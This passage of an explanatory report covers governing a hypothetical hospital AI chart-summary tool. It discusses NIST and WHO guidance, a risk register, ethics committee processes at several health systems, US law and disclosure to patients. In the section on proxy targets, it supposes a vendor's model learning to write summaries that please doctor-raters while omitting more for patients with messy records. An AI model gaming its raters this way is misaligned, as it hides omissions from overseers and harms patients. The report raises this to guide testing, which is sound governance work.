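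The first is to set minimum performance thresholds and use them in the decision to launch (GV-1.3-002). The committee should choose the threshold before it sees any results, because it is easy to decide afterwards that a disappointing figure is good enough. It should also check that the test is large enough to support the decision. If the committee will accept a serious omission in no more than 1% of summaries, a test of 300 summaries is barely large enough, because the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 1% only if the test finds no serious omissions.

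The committee also needs a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). If the hospital has shortened appointments because surgeons no longer read whole records, withdrawing the summaries would mean cancelling appointments or asking surgeons to work from even less information. The plan should therefore specify who will read the records and how many patients the clinic can see without the tool.

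Some of this belongs in the inventory the hospital created at intake. NIST recommends adding each system's human oversight roles, known problems and underlying model version (GV-1.6-003). "The surgeon checks the summary" is too vague for an oversight role. A better entry would name who checks a sample each month, who receives error reports and who can suspend the tool. NIST also tells organisations to define any inventory exemptions for generative AI embedded in other software. A hospital should be reluctant to grant any, since vendors often embed AI in the record system.

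NIST recommends testing human proficiency separately from the AI's capabilities (MP-3.4-004). For the chart-summary tool, one test would compare summaries with records, and another would check whether surgeons can recognise an inadequate summary. Good results on both tests wouldn't establish how surgeons and the tool perform together on a busy morning, so NIST also recommends continually tracking the outcomes of their combined use (MP-3.4-005).

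NIST asks organisations to consider disclosing their use of generative AI to end users, taking into account the disclosure's purpose, audience and frequency, and the likelihood and size of the risk (MP-5.1-003). This is sensible, because users soon ignore a notice that appears on every screen. But the end user of the chart-summary tool is the surgeon, so a hospital could follow this action fully without ever telling a patient.

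The last two actions concern evidence. NIST advises against judging a system on narrow or anecdotal tests (MS-2.5-001), and says that passing a professional licensing exam does not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in that field. If a vendor reports that its model passed a medical exam, or demonstrates it on five tidy records, that is little evidence that the model can find a mention of a blood clot in a badly scanned letter.

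NIST also recommends verifying the sources and citations in a system's output, both before launch and during use (MS-2.5-003). The reviewer has to check that each source exists and supports the statement, since the output can link to a real letter for a claim that the letter does not contain. This check catches many false statements, but it does not detect information missing from the output.

### A risk register for the chart-summary tool

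A risk register is a table that records each risk, what the organisation is doing about it and who is responsible. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft for NIST, Witte (2026) recommends using technology risk registers to build a picture of risk across the whole organisation. Leaders can then compare technology risks with others in financial, mission and reputational terms, according to NIST's announcement of the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026).

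A hospital should be careful with that translation. If nobody traces an omission to the tool, the hospital loses no money and its reputation is unharmed, even though the patient still has the clot. The register below therefore starts from the route to patient harm. The owners and measures are suggestions, and the codes refer to NIST's actions.

| Risk | Route to harm | Action | Owner | Evidence |
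|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The summary leaves out an earlier blood clot, so the surgeon does not discuss the risk or plan to prevent another | Set a maximum omission rate before testing, and do not launch above it (GV-1.3-002) | Chair of the governance committee | Number of serious risks missing from 300 summaries when clinicians compare them with the full records |
| Confabulation | The summary lists no allergies, and the surgeon orders an antibiotic to which the patient is allergic | Link each statement to a note and verify a sample of the links (MS-2.5-003) | Clinical informatics lead | Share of sampled statements that the linked note supports |
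| Human-AI configuration | Surgeons come to trust the summaries and stop opening the records | Test surgeons and tool separately, then track how they perform together (MP-3.4-004, MP-3.4-005) | Patient safety lead | Catch rate: the share of the tool's serious errors that surgeons detect and correct |
| Harmful bias | The tool misses more risks when a patient's letters are not in English, but surgeons trust every summary equally | Compare performance between groups of patients (MS-2.11-002) | Quality lead | Omission rate by language, with the number of patients in each group |
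| Value chain | The vendor replaces the underlying model, so the hospital's test results no longer apply | Require notice of changes in the contract, retest, and halt the tool if it fails (GV-6.2-007, GV-1.3-007) | Head of clinical IT | A log that matches every version in use to a completed test |

The evidence column is the hardest to fill in honestly. For example, if only 30 of the 300 test patients have letters in another language, finding no omissions among them would still be compatible with a true omission rate of about 10%. The quality lead would need to add more of these patients to the test before reporting that the tool works equally well for them.

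Who watches for over-reliance matters too. The head of surgery may also have to keep the clinics running on time, and the clinics will slow down if surgeons start reading the full records again. The patient safety lead has less reason to accept surgeons skipping the records to save time.

The table omits privacy and security because most hospitals already have staff and registers for them. NIST recommends connecting generative AI to an organisation's existing data, IT and legal controls. The privacy officer still needs to know about the new tool and whether the vendor may use patients' records to train its models.

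### What the profile leaves to the hospital

The 1% omission threshold used above does not come from NIST, whose profile contains no numerical thresholds for any risk. The profile advises organisations to set a minimum standard but does not suggest what it should be or how to choose it. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the advice even if one accepted ten times as many serious omissions as the other.

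The profile also has no scale of clinical severity. NIST lists factors to consider when sorting generative AI into risk tiers, including harm to public safety, unreliable decision-making and offensive output, but the list does not distinguish a delay of an hour from a permanent injury. Hospitals already grade the harm from drug errors and falls, and a committee could apply the same grades to AI, although the profile does not make that connection.

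A third weakness is the emphasis on content provenance, which means the origin and history of content. About three dozen of the suggested actions mention provenance, whereas 18 are tagged for confabulation. Provenance is useful in a clinic when it lets a surgeon trace a statement to a note, but many of these actions concern watermarks, digital signatures and fake media. One action is to record when people override the AI and then examine whether the overrides are linked to problems with provenance (MS-4.2-004), although a hospital would first want to know whether the clinician or the AI was right.

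The public working group that informed the profile limited itself to four considerations: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST acknowledges that the profile's actions mainly address these four. The number of actions on a subject therefore reflects the group's scope and doesn't measure the subject's clinical importance.

NIST wrote the profile for every sector and expects organisations to adapt it to their own goals, legal duties and tolerance for risk, so a single threshold would make no sense. One omission in 100 might be fine in a summary of staff meetings but unacceptable in a list of surgical risks. The right figure could differ even between two hospitals, depending on how often their surgeons open the full record.

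This answer works well for thresholds but less well for severity. The difference between a temporary and a permanent injury is the same in every hospital, so a shared severity scale for health care would save each committee from inventing its own and let hospitals compare results. Tailoring also takes staff time. A large teaching hospital may have people who can turn 200 general suggestions into a short clinical policy, but a small rural hospital may have to rely on what its vendor provides.

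### What WHO adds

WHO released *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health: Guidance on large multi-modal models* in January 2024, six months before NIST's profile. Large multi-modal models can take one or more kinds of input, such as text and images, and produce other kinds of output. WHO includes systems such as ChatGPT in this category, so the guidance is relevant to the chart-summary tool.

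The guidance covers five uses in health: diagnosis and clinical care, patients' own use, clerical and administrative work, the training of doctors and nurses, and research, including drug development. WHO gives summaries of patient visits as an example of clerical work. Because of this label, a hospital might put the chart-summary tool in tier 1.

WHO and NIST both include false output, bias, automation bias and weak security among the risks. WHO also explicitly warns about incomplete statements, which covers the missing blood clot better than NIST's definition of confabulation does. WHO's description of automation bias also includes clinicians improperly handing difficult choices to the model. WHO considers effects on whole health systems too, such as whether poorer hospitals and countries can afford the best models.

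The larger difference is that NIST addresses organisations that develop or use AI, while WHO makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, technology companies and health care providers. Some of these would require new law or public money. WHO recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve these models for health care, as resources permit. It also recommends that independent auditors examine models after release when a health system uses them on a large scale, and publish their findings with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

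A hospital can't create a national audit programme, but it can ask a vendor whether anyone independent has examined the product and whether the results are public. It can also adapt WHO's recommendation that developers involve patients and clinicians from early in the design process. A former surgical patient on the governance committee might ask why the tool lists common risks first, when patients may care more about those particular to them.

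WHO also starts from different values than NIST. Its first principle for AI in health is protecting autonomy, and another is promoting people's well-being and safety. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which cover reliability, safety, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. A tool could have all seven and still bring no benefit to patients or weaken their part in a decision. NIST's actions do cover positive effects on individuals, but an ethics committee would want to put benefit and autonomy first.

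WHO's guidance is less practical for daily work than NIST's. It has no equivalent of NIST's coded actions, and it doesn't supply the thresholds missing from NIST's text. A committee could reasonably build its risk register from NIST's text and then use WHO's to check whether the register omits risks to patients.

### NIST's text is under revision

The 2023 framework and the 2024 profile are still current, but NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST wrote the profile under a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the agency has not withdrawn the profile.

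If NIST extended these deletions to the profile, they would affect some sections more than others. The section on information integrity relies heavily on the idea of misinformation, and the one on environmental impacts discusses carbon emissions, but the section on confabulation uses neither idea. The effect on the guidance about harmful bias is harder to predict, because a revision could remove the advice about diverse teams and keep the advice about testing a system on different groups. Whatever NIST decides, a hospital should keep comparing omission rates between languages, because a system could still omit a blood clot recorded in a patient's Portuguese letters.

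The framework's four functions will probably survive. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the Commerce Department in February to preserve the framework's core structure. Their letter described the planned changes as "targeted modifications". Their members have already spent money on following the framework, so the letter is better evidence of what industry wants than of what NIST will do.

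NIST is also preparing a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it on 7 April 2026, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. The US government counts health care as critical infrastructure, so the profile could eventually include the clinical detail that AI 600-1 lacks. The concept note is only a proposal, though, and the profile may stay fairly general because it also has to serve power stations and water companies.

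The vocabulary in newer documents has changed. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The term here refers to ordinary AI systems and doesn't describe their abilities. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page updated on 30 September 2026, still lists both the framework and the critical-infrastructure concept note.

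The most relevant recent work is on handling incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on 2 November that covers harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main guidance on responding to incidents and is considering a separate part for harm that does not involve an attack. A blood clot omitted by the chart-summary tool would belong in that part, because the tool can fail without being attacked.

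Until the revision appears, a hospital can keep using the existing codes, but it should save a dated copy of both documents with its risk register. NIST could renumber or remove an action, and without those copies a later reviewer could not tell what the committee meant by "GV-1.3-002".

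## Carrying out the ethical review

The risk register lists what could go wrong with the chart-summary tool. The governance committee must then decide whether the hospital may use the tool on patients, and on what conditions. Some hospitals ask ethics specialists to prepare this decision, but someone with authority still has to make it.

### Who sits on the committee

*Bridging the governance gap in health artificial intelligence* (Cary, Russell and colleagues, 2026) recommends a committee of nursing leaders, doctors, data scientists, IT and compliance staff, and representatives of patients and families, with input from pharmacists, social workers and case managers. Its main concern is nurses, whom the National Academy of Medicine's 2025 code of conduct for health AI does not explicitly mention. Nurses enter much of the data that clinical AI relies on, and they are often the last people to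 act on its output. For example, a nurse from the surgical clinic might know that colleagues record old blood clots in the nursing assessment, which the chart-summary tool may not search. Cary and colleagues concede that few studies have measured how much nurses' involvement improves a tool, so the case for including them rests mostly on examples like this one.

An ethicist should join the review before the hospital chooses a product, as the trade article *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools Before Use* recommends. Once the hospital has signed a contract, asking whether it needs the tool is much harder. The vendor and the person proposing the tool should attend to answer questions but shouldn't vote.

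Cary and colleagues also recommend a charter that defines the committee's scope and the decisions it can make. Members need protected time too, because a nurse who has to find cover for her shift will miss meetings, and the committee will be without the person who knows where blood clots are recorded.

### The file and the meeting

The committee can't review a product from a demonstration, so the person proposing it should submit a written file. Wells, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)*, describe the intake form at Advocate Health, a large US health system. It covers the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the risks (including the worst case), the evidence on development and performance, and any FDA approval. A committee should also ask for three things that a vendor may not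 volunteer:

- The data the developers used to train and test the model, and what they trained it to produce. The vendor of an LLM may not know everything in the original training text, but it should know how it adapted and tested its own product.
- The alternatives, including doing nothing. For the chart-summary tool, one alternative is a nurse who asks every patient about earlier clots, bleeding and bad reactions to anaesthetics.
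- The groups the tool could affect differently, such as patients whose old letters are not in English, and how many of them the clinic sees.

The order of the meeting matters because early speakers influence later ones. A sensible order starts with the problem and the alternatives, before any impressive demonstration. A data scientist then presents the evidence, and a clinician who would use the tool describes a normal day with it. The patient members speak next, ahead of the senior doctors, who might otherwise sway them. The committee then works through its ethical questions, asks the proposer to leave, and makes its decision. Before the meeting ends, someone writes down the reasons for the decision and who is responsible for each condition.

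### Turning the principles into questions

A committee can use the four principles of medical ethics to form questions with checkable answers, though the principles alone don't determine what it should do with a particular tool. The questions below are suggestions, worded so that "yes" is the reassuring answer. The last column gives plausible answers for the chart-summary tool when the committee first meets to discuss it.

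| Principle | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Can patients find out that AI helped to prepare their consent talk? | No |
| Autonomy | Will surgeons still ask patients what matters to them, beyond the listed risks? | Not known |
| Beneficence | Do patients hear about more of their own risks with the tool than without it? | Not known |
| Beneficence | Does the tool do better than the cheapest alternative? | Not known |
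| Non-maleficence | Has anyone measured how often it omits a serious risk in this hospital's records? | No |
| Non-maleficence | Can a named person switch it off the same day, and can the clinic run without it? | Yes |
| Justice | Did the developers train it to produce what the hospital wants, and not a convenient substitute? | Not known |
| Justice | Does it work as well for patients whose letters are not in English? | Not known |
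| Justice | Will every surgical clinic have it, including the busiest? | Yes |

A "yes" needs a supporting document. "Not known" is the most useful answer because it identifies what the hospital needs to test, but committees often treat it as a weak yes. FAIR-AI guards against this in its in-depth questions by classifying a tool as high-risk if the answer is "uncertain" on whether it could cause significant harm or on whether substantial evidence shows that its benefits outweigh its risks.

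The committee shouldn't add up the answers, because eight reassuring ones can't make up for a tool that often leaves out blood clots. Wells and colleagues rejected a composite score for the same reason. In their framework, one high-risk answer in the in-depth review makes the whole system high-risk.

### How Stanford assesses a tool

Stanford Health Care requires an assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment there. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, called FURM for "fair, useful and reliable AI models". The first of its three stages covers the problem the system is meant to address and the system's likely usefulness, finances and ethics. The second covers the technical and organisational work of deployment, and the third covers plans for evaluating and monitoring the system in use.

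The usefulness estimate comes from simulating the whole workflow, including the staff. One proposal was a model to find undiagnosed peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the legs. The team valued each outcome on a scale where 1 is the life of a healthy, untreated person. Medication raised the value for a patient with moderate disease from 0.85 to 0.90, but lowered it for a person without the disease from 1 to 0.95. One needless prescription therefore cancels the benefit of one useful prescription, so if alerts led straight to medication, the model would do net harm whenever fewer than half of the flagged patients had the disease. For this reason, the proposed workflow first confirms the diagnosis with a test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm. In the simulation, adding nurses stopped helping once the specialists were fully booked.

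For the ethics component, Stanford's team interviews the tool's stakeholders and looks for conflicts between their values. The questions cover responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, non-maleficence and autonomy. Most concern accountability and testing, and the one about whether the tool will improve patients' outcomes appears under non-maleficence. A hospital that copies the list should give patient benefit its own heading.

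The Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI (HEAL-AI) now carries out the ethical review. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, it aims to finish within 30 days. A small team interviews eight to ten people for each tool, including developers, clinicians and patients. It also holds a focus group with a standing panel of patients it has trained in the basics of AI. The patients and a panel of AI ethics experts review the draft report. The final version goes to the Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the proposal goes ahead.

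The full assessment takes longer. Callahan and colleagues had enough staff to complete one stage of an assessment a month and estimated that this meant working on two stages at a time. Under Little's law, the number of jobs in progress equals the completion rate times the average time per job, so each stage takes about two months.

Callahan and colleagues report on the first six proposals. Two of them, the arterial disease model and a tool to improve documentation and billing codes, moved to implementation. The ethics reviews found problems that an accuracy test would have missed. For example, the arterial disease model was meant to reduce missed diagnoses in patients who were not white men, but most of the patients it would screen were white. Better detection of heart attacks in the emergency department might leave other patients waiting longer for an electrocardiogram. The documentation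 tool could raise patients' bills.

But the reasons given for holding back the heart attack model, a cancer outreach model and a sepsis model were all financial. The documentation tool advanced despite the concern about bills. Callahan and colleagues describe a worthy project as one that helps many patients, is financially sustainable, and has ethical problems the hospital can monitor or fix by changing the workflow. This standard is reasonable for a hospital with a limited budget, but it leaves unclear whether an ethical objection alone has ever stopped a profitable tool there.

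An ethicist reviewing a model should also read the financial pages of its report. According to the financial summary in the published sample report on the arterial disease model, a significant part of the hospital's margin would come from tests on patients whom the model had flagged wrongly, so the hospital would earn less if the model became more precise. The report's ethics summary discusses the patient population and possible misuse of the predictions, but not this conflict of interest.

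### How Duke and Advocate Health do it

Duke Health's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight programme places checkpoints along the life of an algorithm. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review, describes four phases. In the first, developers test the model on past records. In the second, the model runs on live data in a silent evaluation. In the third, Duke evaluates its effectiveness in care, and the fourth is general deployment. A team therefore can't deploy a model on the wards based only on good results from past records. This suits sepsis alerts well because their value depends on how nurses respond.

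Advocate Health puts more effort into sorting tools by risk. A data scientist and the leader responsible for the tool work through ten screening questions, and a tool that raises no concern is low-risk. The others get an in-depth review, which rates them moderate-risk or high-risk. Only high-risk tools go to the governance committee. About half of the tools reviewed so far have been low-risk.

One screening question is whether a tool involves consent for treatment. If it does, it is high-risk, however carefully a clinician checks its output. The chart-summary tool would therefore go to Advocate's committee.

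The leader responsible for a deployed tool must regularly confirm that staff still use it as approved, that it delivers the expected benefit and that no new risks have appeared. This takes little effort, but the person confirming the benefit is usually the one who wanted the tool. Wells and colleagues also found that many products lacked the evidence to support deployment, and they say that reviewers must be free to reject a request with inadequate documents. Reviewers who can't reject such requests end up doing research that the vendor should have done.

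### When a model predicts the wrong thing

An accurate model can still be unfair if its developers chose the wrong target (the outcome they train it to predict). Developers often want to predict something that no database records, such as how much care a patient needs, so they choose a substitute that is easy to count. If the substitute understates need more for one group than for another, the model's predictions will too.

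The care-management algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and his co-authors studied in a 2019 *Science* paper underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. The extra-care programme was meant for the patients with the greatest need. Cost can seem a sensible measure of need because sicker patients usually cost more.

The researchers compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. The difference came from the cost data, in which Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in medical costs than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

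The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. A reviewer who checked only those two things would have approved it. The researchers found the error only when they compared the scores with a measure of health. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Their measure of health, a count of chronic conditions, was also a proxy. Patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower costs, so the count probably understated the gap. A committee can't demand a perfect target, but it can ask which patients the developers' chosen target would make look healthier than they are.

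The same problem appeared in one of Stanford's six assessments. The cancer outreach model was trained on data from patients who had come to the emergency department, so it might direct help to people who tend to seek care rather than to equally ill people who stay at home.

Generative AI is trained towards targets too, although they are harder to identify. Suppose the vendor of the chart-summary tool adjusted its model until doctors rated the summaries highly. Doctors like short, clear summaries, and they can't mark down an omission unless they have read the whole record. The model might therefore learn to write summaries that please doctors but leave out more for patients with long or disorganised records. Many of these patients will have moved between hospitals or received care in another language. The committee should ask the vendor what its raters could see when they scored the summaries.

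### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. A 2024 rule under that section applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", a category that includes both AI and paper flowcharts. Since 1 May 2025, covered hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

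The chart-summary tool reads whole records, which contain most of these characteristics, so a hospital should assume the duty covers it. The rule does not prescribe a test or an acceptable difference between groups. What counts as reasonable can depend on the hospital's size and resources, and on what the developer has told it about possible bias. A hospital that has tested its tools on different groups and acted on the results is in a stronger position than one that has only the vendor's assurance.

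Listing each tool's inputs is not enough. The care-management algorithm used age and sex but not race, so a hospital that searched only for race-based tools would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination applies whichever inputs a tool uses.

A separate federal rule, the health IT office's 2024 rule on certified record software, helps hospitals get the information they need. It requires a vendor that supplies a predictive tool as part of its certified product to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include its purpose, uses the developer warns against, its training data, the steps taken to make it fair, its measured performance and its update schedule. The vendor must also publish a summary of how it manages the tool's risks.

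The rule has large gaps. A vendor with no results from an outside test can mark that item as unavailable and still comply. The vendor also doesn't have to supply the information for another company's tool that a hospital connects to the record. The definition of a predictive tool includes models that produce recommendations or analysis. That probably covers the chart-summary tool's list of risks, but a vendor could argue that it doesn't cover a plain summary.

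In December 2025, the office proposed removing the 31-item requirement as part of a wider deregulation. Vendors must keep providing the information unless a final rule ends the requirement, so a hospital should check the current rule before relying on it. The hospital should also require the same items in its purchase contract, because the contract would still bind the vendor after a repeal.

### The four possible decisions

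The committee can refuse a tool, allow a silent trial, approve it with conditions or approve it outright. Under FAIR-AI, the committee has three similar options for high-risk systems: proceed under high-risk conditions, run a pilot or research study, or not proceed. FAIR-AI doesn't allow unconditional approval of these systems, which is a good rule for any tool that could seriously harm a patient.

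Reviewers are right to refuse a proposal when the likely harm outweighs the benefit, or when a simpler alternative would work as well. They should give reasons, so that the proposer knows what would change the decision. Stanford's team discusses possible changes with the proposer after each negative recommendation. For example, the cancer outreach model might become affordable if it covered more types of cancer.

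A silent trial suits a tool that looks promising but has no local evidence. It tests how the tool performs on the hospital's own records without showing clinicians the output. It can't show how clinicians will respond to that output, so success should lead to limited use rather than hospital-wide use.

Conditional approval is likely to be the most common outcome for serious clinical tools, and it is the easiest to get wrong. A condition needs someone responsible for meeting it, a deadline, and a consequence if it is not met. "Surgeons should exercise caution" does not qualify, because nobody can tell whether surgeons have met it.

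### A model decision for the chart-summary tool

The committee's decision on the invented chart-summary tool could read as follows.

> The committee allows an eight-week silent trial of the chart-summary tool in the hip and knee clinic but does not approve it for patient care. The tool may help surgeons find risks in long records, but nobody has measured how often it omits one here, and an omission could lead a patient to accept an operation she would have refused. Surgeons do not see the summaries during the trial, but if a reviewer finds a serious risk that the surgeon has missed, the reviewer tells the surgeon before the operation. The clinical informatics lead has clinicians compare 500 summaries with the full records, including at least 150 for patients with letters in a language other than English. The vendor does not change the model or train on the hospital's records, and it explains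 in writing how it trained and tested the tool. The committee will consider live use in this clinic if no more than one of the 500 summaries omits a serious risk; if, in a simulated clinic, surgeons with the summary and the record miss no more serious risks than surgeons with the record alone; and if the head of surgery agrees not to shorten appointments and the committee has approved a notice for patients. The patient safety lead can stop the trial at any time without asking the committee. Any later approval will end after six months, or when the vendor changes the model, unless the committee renews it. One member voted to refuse because she thought a nurse with three standard questions would find most old clots at lower cost, and the committee has asked for the simulated test to include this alternative.

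The fourth condition follows from the 1% limit in the risk register. If reviewers find one serious omission in 500 summaries, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. The check would take about 170 hours of clinicians' time, at 20 minutes a record.

The fifth condition matters more, because even a 1% rate would mean two serious omissions a day. That rate would be acceptable only if surgeons caught enough of the omissions, and found enough risks they would otherwise have missed, to leave patients better off overall. The dissent is also worth recording, so that the next committee has an alternative to consider if the tool fails later.

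### Three criticisms of ethical review

Principles such as justice and autonomy help a committee find ethical conflicts. Stanford's reviewers, for example, would probably not have asked who might lose access to an electrocardiogram if they had looked only at accuracy. But critics say the principles are too abstract to settle anything, and two committees could agree on all four, however they are worded, and still disagree about the chart-summary tool. If the tool helps most patients but widens a gap between groups, beneficence and justice conflict. The remaining disagreement is about values, and the committee should settle it openly by recording the trade-off it accepted.

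Another complaint is that ethics committees only advise. HEAL-AI makes recommendations, and a committee of hospital and medical school leaders decides. This lets the ethicists write frankly, because they don't have to defend the budget, and leaves the decision with people who can stop a project. HEAL-AI says its work sometimes helps the organisation say no. But leaders can ignore advice that nobody else sees. A hospital can reduce this risk by requiring them to answer each recommendation in writing, and by telling IT staff not to switch on a tool without a recorded decision. Wells and colleagues go further and say that the body handling high-risk systems must have the authority to act.

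The hardest complaint to answer is that review is slow and suits rich hospitals. If a hospital receives 40 proposals a year and can fully assess one a month, it will fall 28 behind in the first year. If it screens out the low-risk half, as Advocate does, it will still fall eight behind. Staff who can't get an answer may use a public chatbot instead. Patient involvement is probably not the main cause of delay. According to Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, the lab's directors and two patient members wrote after a year that the patient panel had given useful advice without slowing assessments. They run or belong to the panel, so an outside check would be welcome, but a focus group is a small part of a two-month process.

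Money is a larger obstacle. Stanford has its own data scientists and ethicists, and it received $1 million to develop its ethical review further, according to Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate a single model into a workflow, so a review that prevents one bad purchase could pay for itself. But a small hospital would need the money for the review before it saw any savings.

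A rural hospital can borrow much of the work for its ethical review. HEAL-AI's *Resources* page offers templates and sample ethics reports, including one on an AI scribe. Wells and colleagues suggest regional partnerships for high-risk systems, but warn that evaluations by outside bodies can introduce bias and conflicts of interest. The hospital can learn from a borrowed report which questions to ask about the chart-summary tool, but someone there still has to check the records for clots that the summaries left out. If the hospital can't spare anyone to do that, it should not use the tool for consent talks.

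## Telling patients that AI is used in their care

Before surgeons can use the chart-summary tool in a live clinic, the governance committee has to approve a notice for patients. The committee must decide how much patients should know and whether they can refuse. NIST's action on disclosure is little help because it concerns a tool's users, who in this case are the surgeons.

Hospitals often use the word "transparency" for three different acts:

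- **General notice:** the hospital tells all its patients that it uses AI, usually on a website, a poster or an admission form.
- **Disclosure at the point of care:** a member of staff tells a patient what a particular tool is doing in her care, at about the time it happens.
- **Consent:** staff explain the tool and ask permission, and the patient can refuse and still be treated.

General notice is the easiest kind of disclosure to give and the least effective. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* describes admission forms so long that patients rarely read or understand them, and calls this "front-door consent" because a patient can only sign or go elsewhere. A patient who signs a form with a sentence about AI on page nine has been notified, but the hospital shouldn't claim that she consented.

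Asking for consent takes staff time and requires an alternative for patients who refuse. A hospital misleads patients if it asks permission for something it will do anyway. Susannah Rose, who co-wrote guidance on when hospitals should notify patients and when they should ask for consent, told Kusterbeck that patients should be more involved when the AI is riskier. She also warned that a long consent process can confuse patients and interfere with good care.

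### What a reasonable patient would find material

US courts use two tests for what a doctor must tell a patient before treatment. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that in about half the states doctors must disclose what a reasonable doctor would, and in the other half they must disclose what a reasonable patient would find material. The best-known statement of the patient-based test comes from *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), in which a surgeon operated on a young man's back without telling him that the surgery could paralyse him. The court held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to give it weight when deciding whether to have the treatment.

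A patient who sues must also show that the undisclosed risk came about, and that she or a prudent person in her position would have decided differently if she had known. Suppose the patient with the earlier blood clot develops another clot after her operation. Her best claim would probably be that the surgeon never told her about her raised risk of clots, and she could make it without mentioning AI. It would be harder to claim that the surgeon should have told her about the chart-summary tool, because she would have to persuade the court that knowing about it would have changed her decision to have the operation.

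When Cohen wrote, courts had not decided whether a doctor's use of AI is material, so he compared it with things they had considered. If AI is one more input to a doctor's thinking, like a journal article or a half-remembered lecture, the doctor has no duty to mention it. AI could also resemble a substitute doctor. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient asked for a particular urologist, two of the urologist's colleagues operated instead, and New Jersey's highest court held that the patient could sue. This comparison is stronger when doctors adopt the AI's recommendation automatically. A third comparison is with a doctor's undisclosed financial interest, which might apply when a hospital adopts AI to cut costs.

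Cohen concluded that doctors would generally not be liable for failing to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. He thought a patient would have a more plausible claim if the doctor gave a false answer when asked about AI, if nobody could explain how the AI worked, or if it had an outsized role in the decision. Five years later, the law professor Sara Gerke gave much the same view in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025). She said there was little case law and that current doctrine does not necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

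It is unclear whether the materiality test requires telling patients that AI is used, because "reasonable patient" can mean two things. It can refer to what most patients care about or to what they have good reason to care about, and a survey can measure only the first. A risk of paralysis is material under both meanings. But many patients may care about the use of AI even if a court or an ethicist thinks it should make no difference to them.

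### Do clinicians owe patients disclosure?

Surveys support the argument that clinicians should disclose AI because patients care about it. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites recent results: 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on AI, only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified.

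These figures show that people want to know, but not that the information would change their decisions. A patient may want to know that software will examine her mammogram and still choose to have it. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, makes this point against Jessica Findley and her co-authors, who argue that AI is material because disclosing it would change many patients' decisions. He replies that researchers have found that people are reluctant to rely on algorithms themselves, but not that they avoid doctors who use them.

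Hatherley, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, also argues that patients' preferences alone can't create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but the doctor would not have to tell them. The example is convincing about preferences in general but less so about AI, because a doctor's sexuality doesn't affect the quality of the advice, whereas an AI summary can make the advice wrong. A legislature can also require disclosure simply because most voters want it, even if doctors have no ethical duty to disclose.

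*Race in the Machine*, in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues that people of colour should know when AI helps to manage their health because it probably reproduces centuries of unequal care. This reason doesn't depend on surveys. The care-management algorithm that underestimated the severity of Black patients' illness supports the concern. However, telling those patients about the algorithm would not have corrected their scores, and none of them could have detected the error from their own case alone.

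Hatherley argues that clinicians do nothing wrong by not disclosing AI that supports their decisions. His argument covers only tools that inform a clinician's judgement and don't keep learning after approval. He points out that doctors don't list the textbooks behind their advice, even though textbooks also contain value judgements, such as how far to lower a diabetic patient's blood sugar at the risk of a dangerous low. If a tool is unsafe, he says, the hospital should fix it, limit its role or stop using it. He adds that if every patient could refuse AI, hospitals might have to maintain a second set of scanners and other equipment without it.

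The textbook comparison works well for a tool that finds guidelines, but less well for the chart-summary tool, which does some of the reading that patients assume the surgeon has done. A patient who believes her surgeon has read the whole record has no reason to mention her old clot.

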